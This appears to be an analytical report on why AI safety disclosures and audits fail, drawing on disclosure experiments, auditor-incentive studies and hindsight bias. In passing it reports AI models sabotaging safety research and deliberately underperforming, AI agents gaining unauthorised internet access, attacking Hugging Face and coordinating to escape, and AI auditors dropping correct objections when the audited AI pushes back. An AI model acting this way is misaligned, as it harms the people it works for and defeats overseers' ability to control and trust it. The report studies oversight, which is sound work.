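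*EvalCards* (2025) found that companies often release scores without saying what each test is supposed to measure. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that developers of models anyone can download frequently warn in their documentation that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing the tests, the failures that testers saw or the conditions in which safety gets worse. The people who build products on these models often have no auditor to ask for these details on their behalf.

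A more recent review by Simula, a Norwegian research institute, suggests that the problem persists. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest results, some of which depend on internal testing methods or very large computing budgets. The card disclosed that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks, but Simula thought Anthropic had placed this inconspicuously beneath a reassuring headline. Simula found similar weaknesses in OpenAI's and Google's cards, and said Anthropic gave more information than either company about how its models compare with competitors'.

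### Does the curse of knowledge cause these gaps?

The missing details are often ones that everybody on a testing team would know, such as the number of attempts or the format of the questions. The curse of knowledge would lead to omissions like these, but an omission alone does not prove it. Reed and colleagues suggest that it may not have occurred to the companies to report some details, which is similar to the bias. They also suggest that companies may have wanted to protect trade secrets, avoid helping attackers, or keep test questions out of future training data. A company may also leave something out because it looks bad.

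Some of the evidence counts against the bias as an explanation. Simula reports that Anthropic stopped disclosing certain details about test material that had leaked into its training data. The staff who used to publish these details presumably knew that readers lacked them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) lists what evaluators should report so that readers can interpret a test: the model's tools and computing budget, how the evaluators drew out its abilities, and how they checked for cheating or deliberate underperformance. It cites a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a tenfold increase in the computing budget improved performance by up to 59%. Whoever wrote this list does not think the context is obvious, though other staff at OpenAI still might.

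The most detailed case is Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR criticised the report for not supporting its conclusion, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what it learned from corresponding with the company. Anthropic's argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the risk report, none of them thought it could.

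How Anthropic ran the survey changes what that result means:

- The lowest probability that employees could choose was "unlikely", meaning anything below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as evidence of safety.
- Five employees first gave a different answer, which Anthropic had disclosed. Anthropic contacted them, and one never directly answered the question. The risk report still counted this person among those who thought the model fell short.
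- The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the tools around the model. The risk report left out the word "modest", which made the finding sound slightly stronger.
- The survey's introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. METR thought this might have nudged them towards reassuring answers.

All four points are context, because none is a fact about what the model can do. A person who had read the survey would probably not notice the missing word. But the missing word and the miscounted answer both made the model look safer, which innocent failures to explain would not always do, though two mistakes are too few to show a pattern.

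Other reviews found little missing. METR (2025) judged an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, to be clear and reasonably complete. METR saw few places where a little more information could have significantly changed its opinion of the conclusions. METR (2026) also found the evidence in the next sabotage report generally clear. Both reports made long arguments that Anthropic knew an outside reviewer would examine, so its staff may have explained more than they would in an ordinary system card.

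### What an auditor can learn by asking

METR's questions fixed part of the problem with the survey. Assuming Anthropic would correct the count, METR had no remaining complaint about how the company presented its evidence, but it still thought the survey was weak evidence. For its earlier review of the sabotage report, METR had sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions and received answers.

Questions about context are relatively easy to prepare. Every test has a budget, a scoring method and a number of attempts, so an auditor can use the same checklist for every developer. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers one such checklist, covering who the auditor was, what they examined, their methods, the resources they had, the integrity of the process and how others reviewed it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results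 for GPT-5 were not misleading. Answers can vary in depth, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes developers that only make assertions about their own tests from those that hand over full reports and transcripts.

Content is harder to ask about. An auditor who has never heard of the code that gets past the filter cannot ask about it by name. A general question such as "What weaknesses do you know of?" may help, but the same bias could affect the answer, because staff could again leave out a weakness that they think is common knowledge.

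An auditor working inside the company has more chances to come across such facts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators get any information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share. The paper describes a METR employee who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's staff did not know about these either, questioning them would not have revealed the vulnerabilities.

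## Do buyers draw the right conclusions from labels and silence?

A biased seller can bring good products back to a market only if buyers draw the right conclusions from the seller's behaviour, such as taking a high price as a sign of safety. An auditor faces a similar task when a safety report leaves out a test. The omission may be evidence of a bad result, because developers have more reason to leave out bad results than good ones. In experiments, buyers mostly learn too little from such omissions, although in theory they can learn everything they need.

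### Why silence should mark the worst product

Suppose five developers have each tested a product, and the scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Buyers know this, but not which developer got which score. Publishing a score is free, and nobody can publish a false one. Every developer wants buyers to think as highly of its product as possible.

1. If nobody publishes, buyers treat every product as average, with a score of 3. The developer with the 5 does better by publishing.
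2. The remaining silent products average 2.5, so the developer with the 4 publishes too.
3. The average falls to 2, and the developer with the 3 publishes. It then falls to 1.5, and the developer with the 2 publishes.
4. Only the developer with the 1 is still silent, and buyers can work out its score without seeing it.

Economists call this unraveling. The best sellers leave the silent group by disclosing, and buyers end up fully informed, whereas in Akerlof's market the best sellers leave the market itself and trade collapses. If unraveling worked in practice, there would be little need for laws that force companies to disclose.

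Buyers often don't draw the right conclusions. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, point out that many restaurants posted their hygiene grades only when they had to, and many universities publicised only the rankings in which they did well. They also cite research by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo on films that studios kept from critics before release. These films tended to be worse, and audiences don't seem to have fully realised it.

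Examples like these can't show that buyers are naive, because silence has other causes. Disclosure may be expensive or create legal risk. Some sellers avoid testing their products so that nobody can ask for the results. This last cause seems especially important for AI, where outsiders often can't tell whether a developer withheld a bad result or never ran the test.

### A laboratory test

Jin and colleagues removed these complications in an experiment at Harvard Business School with 324 people, mostly students. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired a sender with a receiver and showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, and senders earned more when those guesses were high. Everyone knew these rules and knew that all five numbers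 were equally likely.

Unraveling predicts that senders will report every number except perhaps 1, and that receivers will guess 1 whenever a sender is silent. After each round, some groups learned the true number and their earnings, while others learned nothing. Some groups kept the same roles throughout, and others switched.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
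|---|---|---|---|
| Senders with a 1 who stayed silent | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Senders with a 2 who stayed silent | 58% | 57% | 50% |
| Senders with a 3 who stayed silent | 18% | 22% | 15% |
| Average hidden number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Overestimate in the last 15 rounds | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. They guessed well below the overall average of 3, but without feedback they still overestimated hidden numbers by about half a point. This made it profitable to hide a 2, and more than half of the senders who had a 2 hid it.

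Confusion about the rules doesn't explain much of this, because receivers usually guessed correctly when they could see the number. Lack of effort doesn't explain much either. When Jin and colleagues raised the stakes tenfold for one extra decision, receivers still lost about 9% of what the best guess would have earned on average, compared with about 10% before. Giving receivers statistics on how often senders had reported each number made no significant difference. Telling them the truth after every round did help, and had almost eliminated the overestimate by the end.

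The efficiency argument needs sellers who misjudge buyers and buyers who understand sellers. This experiment found something close to the reverse. Senders in the fixed-role group thought receivers guessed 2.27 on average after silence, and the true figure was 2.24. With a bias weight of 0.5, these senders would have expected about 2. In the other group without feedback, senders expected 2.14 and the true figure was 2.28, which leaves room for a small bias. This is only a weak test of the curse of knowledge, because the instructions made it obvious that receivers could not see a hidden number, and a developer's staff get no such reminder.

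### Does a partial report make people more suspicious?

A safety report usually covers many tests, so readers can see that the developer published some results and not others. This might make them more suspicious than complete silence would. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tested this with 120 students at the University of Maryland. Half played a game much like the one at Harvard, without feedback. The other half played a version in which the sender had two secret numbers and could report both, one or neither.

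Senders with two numbers reported bad ones (1s and 2s) 33% of the time, compared with 17% in the game with one number. Their stated beliefs explain the increase, because they expected receivers to be more sceptical about a missing number. But receivers were no more sceptical. In both games, their average guess after silence was close to 3, as if they had learned nothing from it.

An AI developer that expects readers to notice gaps may publish more, even if readers would have missed them. That effect could fade as developers learn how readers react, which the students had no way to learn.

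### Cursed equilibrium

The usual explanation for the receivers' mistake is cursed equilibrium, Eyster and Rabin's theory that people underestimate how much others' actions depend on what those others know. In this theory, people still correctly predict how often others take each action. A cursed receiver may know that about a third of senders stay silent, yet act as if silence were nearly as likely after a 5 as after a 1.

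For a silent sender, the theory implies roughly this guess:

guess = χ × average of all numbers + (1 − χ) × average of hidden numbers

Here χ is again the strength of the mistake, from 0 to 1, and a receiver with a χ of 1 guesses 3. The Harvard averages imply a χ of about 0.4 without feedback and 0.16 with it. These figures are rough. In Jin and colleagues' own model, which allows for confusion and kindness, the value without feedback is anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.59. The Maryland guesses imply a χ close to 1.

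The averages also hide large differences between people. Most individual estimates at Harvard were near one extreme or the other, so some receivers understood silence well while others ignored it. In a market, a biased seller's high price might therefore win back buyers who understand silence but not those who ignore it.

The curse of knowledge is a mistake made by the informed side of a deal, while cursedness, the mistake described by cursed equilibrium, is made by the uninformed side. Suppose a developer's report doesn't mention a failed test. The staff show the curse of knowledge if they left it out because they thought the auditor already knew. The auditor shows cursedness by not considering that developers are more likely to leave out failures. Both can happen in the same audit, and then neither side realizes that the auditor doesn't know about the failed test.

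*Projection Equilibrium* explains uninformed buyers differently. People may also project their ignorance, so a buyer who doesn't know a product's quality exaggerates the chance that the seller doesn't know it either. Such a buyer would have no reason to infer anything from the seller's silence. An auditor would be making the same mistake by wrongly assuming that a developer who doesn't mention a test probably never ran it.

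### Does experience help?

Evidence from auctions suggests that experience helps, but slowly. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, report that the winner's curse persists in the laboratory despite high stakes and moderate experience, and fades only among extremely experienced bidders. In a 1989 experiment, managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts at work, did no better than students. Cohen and Li think it plausible that the managers relied on industry rules of thumb in their jobs and did not apply them in an unfamiliar setting.

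The researchers expected this mistake to be worst in new markets and in markets where participants come and go. The market for AI safety claims is new, and a bank buying its first AI agent has no past purchases to learn from.

Older evidence from a market with real buyers is a little more hopeful. In an experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey that Eyster and Rabin reanalysed, sellers could reveal or hide an object's value before auctioning it. They hid the value of 85 of 240 objects. These objects were worth 31 cents on average, and the winning bids averaged 39 cents. Among people who had already played more than ten rounds, the averages were 23 and 27 cents, so buyers still overpaid, but by half as much.

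These sellers also hid too many objects. Given what buyers bid, it paid to hide only objects worth less than 39 cents. Those objects would have been worth about 20 cents on average. Eyster and Rabin infer that sellers thought buyers were more gullible than they were. A seller with the curse of knowledge would likely make the opposite mistake and think buyers could partly see the hidden value.

Buyers may find it easier to learn from a price than from silence. Eyster and Rabin suggest that people are less likely to ignore what an action reveals when they have seen the action. Buyers see a high price, but they can easily overlook a missing test result. The experiments on silence may therefore understate how well buyers learn from prices.

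### When both sides are biased

The two mistakes have different effects on disclosure. Suppose that product quality runs evenly from 0 to 100, and that buyers pay what they think a product is worth. A seller with a bias weight of w thinks that a silent product will fetch

w × its true quality + (1 − w) × what buyers really pay for silent products

If disclosure is free, unraveling still happens for any w below 1, because a seller whose product is better than buyers assume gains by disclosing, even though the bias makes the gain look smaller. The bias matters when disclosure has a cost, because the apparent gain has to cover it. With a w of 0.5, the product has to exceed what buyers assume by twice the cost for disclosure to seem worthwhile.

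The table shows what happens if disclosure costs the seller 5 and sellers correctly predict how uninformed buyers react to silence.

| Seller's bias (w) | Buyers' cursedness (χ) | Sellers stay silent below | Buyers pay for a silent product | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 40 | 35 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 47 | 37 | 23 |

The sellers' bias makes more sellers stay silent, but buyers who interpret silence correctly still pay the right price on average. The buyers' mistake makes them overpay, and in this example it also increases silence much more than the sellers' bias does. Which effect on silence is larger depends on the cost of disclosure. If disclosure cost 20, a seller bias of w = 0.5 would by itself double the share of silent sellers from 40% to 80%.

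Publishing an existing test score takes a developer little effort, so cursed readers are probably the bigger problem there. Writing a full explanation of the test takes more staff time, and the developer's own bias could matter more in that case.

### A simulated market for AI systems

Erlei and colleagues tested how people choose between AI systems when they don't know which ones are good. The 330 participants, recruited online, made ten decisions in each of three tasks: spotting skin cancer in images, approving loans and detecting fake hotel reviews. Each correct answer earned 30 coins. For every decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. The set of systems changed every time, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

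Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad ones, or lemons, depending on the group. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

Some groups saw no information about quality. Others saw a partial label, which gave each system's accuracy in testing. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the lemons, which performed badly in use because of poor training data. Buyers could therefore be sure a system was a lemon only if its score was low. Each of these six groups had 50 people. Another 30 people, in a market with nine lemons, also saw a rating of the training data, which identified the one good system.

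The stated accuracies imply the following chances that a delegated decision would be right:

| | Three lemons | Six lemons | Nine lemons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label, system chosen at random | 68% | 45% | 23% |
| Partial label, high score chosen | 81% | 65% | 34% |
| Full information, good system chosen | not tested | not tested | 90% |

Multiplying these chances by 30 coins gives the expected payoff. A typical person could earn 16.5 coins per decision by working alone, so delegating had a higher expected payoff whenever the chance was above 55%.

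People delegated less when there were more lemons, but they didn't adjust nearly enough. Across the groups with no label or a partial one, they delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were lemons, even though delegating was the better choice for most people. With nine lemons, they still delegated about a third, although most of those decisions were likely to be wrong. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Thirty rounds of feedback barely improved these estimates.

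Partial labels helped people choose better systems but did not change how often they delegated. With three lemons, the labels were worth about 36 extra coins per ten decisions, or 1.2 more correct answers. With six lemons, they were worth about 24 coins. With nine, the gain was only 8 coins and could have been due to chance. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people found the labels harder to use when lemons were common. The labels were also less informative then, because three of the four systems with high scores were lemons.

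Full information produced a much larger gain, of about 91 coins per ten decisions. But people still delegated only 57.7% of decisions to systems they could see were right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 of the roughly 810 coins they could have expected by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and distrust of AI as possible reasons. The result weakens the efficiency argument, because some buyers would turn down a good product even if a seller's bias revealed its quality perfectly.

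The experiment provides more evidence about labels than about silence. No seller chose what to disclose, so a missing label revealed nothing about a system, and people were right to ignore it. Prices could not reveal quality either, because people gave up the same thing to use any system, the chance to answer the question themselves. The results therefore can't show whether buyers would understand a biased developer's prices or omissions.

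The participants were not professional auditors, who have training and can ask questions. Quality in the experiment meant accuracy and good training data, not safety. Erlei and colleagues warn that people might underestimate risks even under full disclosure if the hidden quality were something like safety, which is harder to measure and explain. The participants also found out after every decision whether it was right, whereas buyers get almost no feedback when disasters are rare.

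## When do auditors misread developers' safety claims?

Unlike the buyers in these experiments, auditors are supposed to doubt what a developer tells them, but they can still judge a safety claim too favorably or too harshly. Before an accident, an auditor may trust the claim too much because of a bias or because the developer is paying for the audit. After an accident, an auditor who knows what went wrong may think the developer's staff should have foreseen it.

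### Auditors who think the developer fears a check

Auditors usually know better than the developer how much checking they have the time and skill to do. If they have the curse of knowledge, they will overestimate how well the developer knows this. The persuasion model in *Projection Equilibrium* shows how this can lead them to trust favourable reports too much.

In the model, an adviser knows whether a product is good or bad, and the two are equally likely. The adviser earns a fee for a favourable report, but loses reputation if a receiver checks the report and finds it false. Everyone knows these incentives. Receivers differ in how much a check would cost them, and only they know their own cost. A receiver who checks learns the truth, and one who doesn't has to judge how likely the product is to be good. In AI safety, the adviser could be a developer who gains extra sales instead of a fee,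 with an auditor as the receiver. The adviser could also be an auditor whom the developer pays, with customers as the receivers.

The adviser doesn't know who can check, and lies to all receivers equally often by calling some bad products good. Unbiased receivers expect this and discount favourable reports by the right amount. Receivers with a bias of w think there is a probability w that the adviser knows their checking cost. Those with fairly low checking costs therefore think the adviser would rarely risk lying to them, and they trust the report too much. Receivers whose costs are too high for checking to be worthwhile trust it too little, because they expect the adviser to take advantage of them.

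In the table's example, an adviser who is caught loses 100. Receivers' checking costs are spread evenly from zero to twice the most a check could be worth, so half of receivers never check.

| Fee | Receivers' bias (w) | Bad products called good | Correct belief that a product is good after a favourable report | Most trusting receivers' belief | Least trusting receivers' belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
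| 40 | 0 | 38% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 55% | 64% | 78% | 56% |
| 60 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 67% | 50% |

At a fee of 40, which creates a moderate conflict of interest, the bias makes the adviser lie more, because some receivers who would have checked the report now assume the adviser is afraid to lie to them. Too much scepticism is still the more common mistake, as just over half of receivers trust an unchecked report too little and about 12% trust it too much.

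At a fee of 60, the adviser calls every product good, so a favourable report gives no information about the product. The receivers who never check know this. Some of those who could afford a check still believe the report, because they think the adviser may have been honest for fear that they would check. Nobody is too sceptical any more, so all the mistakes favour the adviser. *Projection Equilibrium* calls this uniform credulity. Despite the name, only about 6% of receivers here are too trusting. With a bias of 0.8, the figure is 22%.

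Making the product more complex can have the same effect as raising the fee, because fewer receivers can check and the adviser lies more. This works only up to a point, because if nobody could check, everyone would know that the reports were worthless. If everyone could check easily, the adviser would have to be honest. Receivers are therefore credulous only when they have some expertise but not enough. This fairly describes an auditor who can question a model from outside but can't see its training data or repeat the developer's internal tests. Such an auditor may assume that no developer would risk overstating a result to a technical reader.

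Banning the fee helps because the adviser then has no reason to lie. Telling receivers about the fee doesn't help, because everyone in the model already knows about it. Capping the fee has mixed effects. In the example, cutting it from 60 to 40 makes the adviser honest more often and reduces the largest overestimate from 17 points to 14, but the receivers who can't check, whose belief was correct before, now trust the report 8 points too little.

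Whether disclosure would work depends on why people are credulous. *Projection Equilibrium* cites Malmendier and Shanthikumar's finding that small investors take analysts' favourable recommendations too literally. Those investors may have the bias, or they may not think about the analysts' incentives. Inderst and Ottaviani modelled the second case in 2012 and found that disclosing the conflict of interest does help. Nobody seems to have tested which explanation fits people who read AI safety reports.

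### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of the more polluting ones have had to submit a yearly audit from a firm they chose and paid. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

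The system had safeguards on paper. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to requalify every two years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the researchers made four changes for the rest:

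1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges measured the pollution again for a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

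Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air. When the colleges measured particles at these plants, 59% of readings were over the limit. Auditors had reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, while the colleges found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied.

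The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. This is strong evidence that the change in incentives, rather than the arrival of more honest auditors, caused the drop.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, whom the regulator punished most severely, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme readings.

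The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution at these plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the changes would work well separately. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, an audit firm could gain from a reputation for leniency even with some re-checks.

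The blog gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was so bad that almost any independent auditing would have looked good beside it, which is a reasonable warning against expecting an 80% improvement elsewhere. But the regulator was convinced enough to require random assignment from 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

These auditors either knew the true readings or had avoided finding out, so they did not misread the evidence, and the curse of knowledge played little part. For AI, the experiment mainly shows that payment can ruin an audit even when the auditor understands the evidence. The re-checks would be harder to copy for AI because, although a second team can repeat a test on the same version of a model, no instrument can measure whether a developer was right to conclude that "the risk is low".

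### Who pays AI evaluators?

In 2026, the AI evaluator METR relied on donations. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it access and free tokens (units of model use). METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It reported about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, so donations can support a large evaluator.

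Other evaluators take money from developers, as Accenture does from Anthropic. OpenAI said in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had paid some private consultants for testing, but that payment didn't depend on their findings. Transluce is unpaid, but there seems to be no public information on whether OpenAI pays Apollo Research or Goodfire for their current assessments.

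Charnock and colleagues recommend paying evaluators regardless of their findings, which removes the most obvious kind of bribe. But an evaluator who wants another contract still has a reason to be lenient, as Stein and colleagues warn about auditors chosen by the company they audit. The prospect of more work can act like the adviser's fee in Madarász's model.

Evaluators who take no money from developers may still depend on them for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. METR could survive without any one company's tokens, but it could not review a private risk report that the company refused to share. Personal finances matter too. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they might audit.

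Brundage and colleagues suggest public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and limits on auditors selling other services to the companies they audit. AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluations, already requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. These measures are sensible, but Gujarat's safeguards achieved little while factories still chose and paid their auditors. None of the arrangements between AI developers and evaluators described so far assigns the evaluator at random.

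### Paying auditors to catch problems

A model in *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) suggests that a government would drive good AI auditors away if it paid them a reward for every unsafe company they caught.

In the model, auditors choose whether to invest in good tools, and AI companies see that choice before they decide how careful to be. Auditors and companies gradually copy their most successful peers. Investing lowers an auditor's profit from 0 to −1 but, in the main example, gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. Auditors that don't invest catch none.

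Rewarding auditors for each catch fails when companies behave safely only if they face a good auditor. A good auditor then has nothing to catch and gets a payoff of −1, while a poor auditor gets 0. Auditors therefore stop investing in being good, and the companies go back to being unsafe.

Bova and colleagues propose paying every auditor in advance and taking the money back from any who miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. With a payment of 1.2, a good auditor facing these companies keeps the money and earns 0.2, while a poor auditor loses it and earns 0. In general, if poor auditors never catch anyone, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being a good auditor.

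This logic is convincing, but it depends on the government finding out what auditors missed. If the failure that matters is rare, a bad auditor could keep the payment for years. The benefit is also weaker in simulations with 10 AI companies instead of 50, which is a concern because there are only a few frontier developers. Even in the main simulation, some auditors continue to do poor work, and the scheme can slow companies down when the risk is too low to justify the delay.

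To take the money back, the government must also judge what an auditor should have caught, and by then it already knows about the failure.

### Judging people after an accident

People who know how something turned out tend to exaggerate how predictable it was, a form of the curse of knowledge called hindsight bias. In *Information Projection*, Madarász (2012) models an evaluator who judges an expert's skill using information learned after the event. A biased evaluator acts as if the expert could have had this information at the time.

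Suppose half of a developer's safety reviewers are skilled. Using the evidence available before a release, skilled reviewers catch a certain kind of flaw 60% of the time and the others catch it 20% of the time. If they had known everything the evaluator learns afterwards, skilled reviewers would have caught it 90% of the time and the others 30%. The table shows how likely the evaluator thinks a reviewer is to be skilled.

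| Evaluator's bias (w) | After a catch | After a miss | Average over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 45% |
| 1 | 75% | 12.5% | 37.5% |

The evaluator is too surprised by misses and so underrates the reviewers on average. Judgements after a catch are correct here only because the later information would have helped both kinds of reviewer in the same proportion. If it would have helped skilled reviewers more, the evaluator would also credit reviewers with too much skill after a success that was partly luck.

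Experts who expect this treatment can protect themselves by changing what information they collect. In Madarász's main example, a radiologist with an unclear X-ray decides which other tests to order. If evaluators will later see a second scan anyway, the radiologist has a reason to order it now, even if it adds too little to justify the cost. Ordering it narrows the gap between what the radiologist knew and what evaluators will know. Madarász calls such information a substitute for what evaluators learn later, because having one makes the other less useful.

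The opposite happens with a complement, which becomes more useful when combined with the later information. An early mammogram may show only a faint shadow, but that shadow looks like an obvious tumour to anyone who knows where the tumour grew, so the radiologist may look more competent without the mammogram.

The same could happen to a note in a developer's files. Suppose a tester writes that a model "behaved oddly" in one run. The note is too vague to help anyone before the release, but after an accident it looks like a clear warning. Suppose too that, without the note, the later information would not have helped anyone catch the flaw. A fully biased evaluator's average judgement of the tester is then 50% if the tester writes nothing and 37.5% if the note is on file, which gives a tester who cares about their reputation a reason not to write it.

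Doctors' behaviour fits these predictions. Madarász cites a survey of 824 doctors in high-risk specialities in Pennsylvania, 93% of whom said they practised defensive medicine. This included both ordering unnecessary tests and avoiding useful ones. For example, 54% of the radiologists said they often avoided medically efficient mammograms. The survey can't show that hindsight bias is the cause, because doctors might also fear lawsuits from patients and juries who are unfair in other ways.

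Stronger rewards and penalties don't solve the problem. They may change how many tests the radiologist orders, but the radiologist still gains by choosing the wrong mix. Raising everyone's score to allow for the bias fails for the same reason. Madarász suggests examining successes more often than failures. In the example, an evaluator who examined only the catches would judge every case correctly, and could still work out from the number of catches how often a reviewer missed something.

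### Reviewing an AI incident

A recent case shows where hindsight could and could not mislead a reviewer. The campaign group Not For Private Gain has criticised OpenAI over a 2026 incident in which AI agents gained unauthorised access to the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to the group's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), the agents carried out more than 17,000 actions in a weekend. The group lists decisions OpenAI's staff made, including how to test and supervise a model of unknown ability and how soon to resume after a partial fix.

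Hindsight is most likely to mislead reviewers when they judge the earliest of these decisions. A reviewer who knows that the agents broke out may struggle to imagine how the original test plan looked to people who didn't know this. Hindsight bias is a weaker defence of the later decisions. Not For Private Gain says staff had by then discovered that models were coordinating to escape, so a reviewer doesn't need hindsight to ask whether they resumed too soon.

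Madarász's model suggests that staff who expect a harsh review will run more of the standard tests that investigators would repeat anyway and write down fewer vague worries. This would leave auditors worse off, because standard test results are among the easier things to request, while a vague worry may be the only trace of a near miss.

Reviewing mainly successes seems a poor fit for AI accidents, because the public needs to know why a serious failure happened. A developer could investigate the causes of every failure but judge its safety staff on a sample that includes many uneventful releases. The people who judge a decision could also read the file as it stood when the decision was made, before they learn the outcome. Asking them to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough, since the same instruction did not work on Anderson's auditors.

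### Do scepticism, reputation and access help?

Auditors learn professional scepticism, the habit of questioning evidence even when they have no particular reason to distrust a client. This should help against plain naivety, but it may do less against the credulity in Madarász's model. Receivers in that model know that the adviser has a reason to lie, but wrongly think the adviser is afraid to lie to them in particular. Having to justify a conclusion may not be enough either, because accountability alone did not reduce the curse of knowledge in Kennedy's experiment. A fixed rule, such as repeating a random 20% of a developer's tests, would be more reliable than scepticism because it doesn't depend on how much the auditor trusts the developer.

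Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors' reputations depend almost entirely on the quality of their work. Madarász's model already includes a loss of reputation for an adviser who is caught, and the effect of that loss depends only on its size relative to the fee. A reputation for good work also helps auditors only if the people who choose them value it, and in Gujarat those people preferred leniency.

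A developer that has worked with the same auditor for several years knows roughly what that auditor can check. The auditor is then right to believe that the developer tailors its claims to this, and should become less credulous. However, the developer also learns where the auditor never looks. Changing auditors regularly would reduce this problem and prevent friendships from affecting the audit, but Charnock and colleagues note that each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems.

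Deep enough access should make auditors less credulous, because it makes claims easier to check. But in Madarász's model, receivers who can't check at all may know that a favourable report is worthless, while those with a modest ability to check start to believe it. A short audit with limited access might therefore make an auditor more trusting than no access would, though no experiment has tested this on AI auditors.

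Deep access helps against hindsight bias mainly because an evaluator who was inside the company before an accident has their own notes on how the evidence looked then. Those notes should make it easier to judge what the staff could have known, provided the evaluator isn't also defending their own failure to notice the problem.

Close contact also gives the developer more chances to explain a problem away. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment in which AI models audited 150 cases about purchasing, access to systems and model documentation. In each case, the evidence fell just short of justifying approval. All 25 auditors that heard no reply from the audited side correctly withheld approval. When the audited side, also an AI model, could respond, the auditor dropped a correct objection without new evidence in 12% of cases. Reminding the auditor to stay independent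 reduced this to 4%.

Human auditors may behave differently, and 25 cases are too few to show that the risk without a reply is zero. But these AI auditors had no fee or future contract to protect, so financial independence from the developer may not be enough. Strange Loop Canon suggests that an auditor who has called a claim unsupported should approve it only after receiving new evidence or explaining why the missing evidence is no longer necessary. The article notes that this rule could be too strict, because a better explanation of the same facts is sometimes a good reason to change a judgment.

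## How do insurers price AI risks they cannot observe?

An insurer who trusts a weak safety claim has to cover the losses, while an auditor who makes the same mistake may never lose money over it. Insurers therefore have a strong reason to find out how safe a developer is. They also set the premium themselves, so a developer's bias has little effect on it.

### A premium that drives out safe developers

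Suppose half of AI developers are safe and expect losses of $2 million a year, while the other half are unsafe and expect losses of $10 million. Each would pay up to $1 million more than its expected loss to be rid of the risk, so a safe developer would pay up to $3 million and an unsafe one up to $11 million. Every policy therefore creates a gain of $1 million before the insurer's running costs.

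An insurer that can't tell safe developers from unsafe ones must charge $6 million to break even if everyone buys. Safe developers won't pay that much, so only unsafe ones remain and the premium rises to $10 million. This adverse selection halves the total gain.

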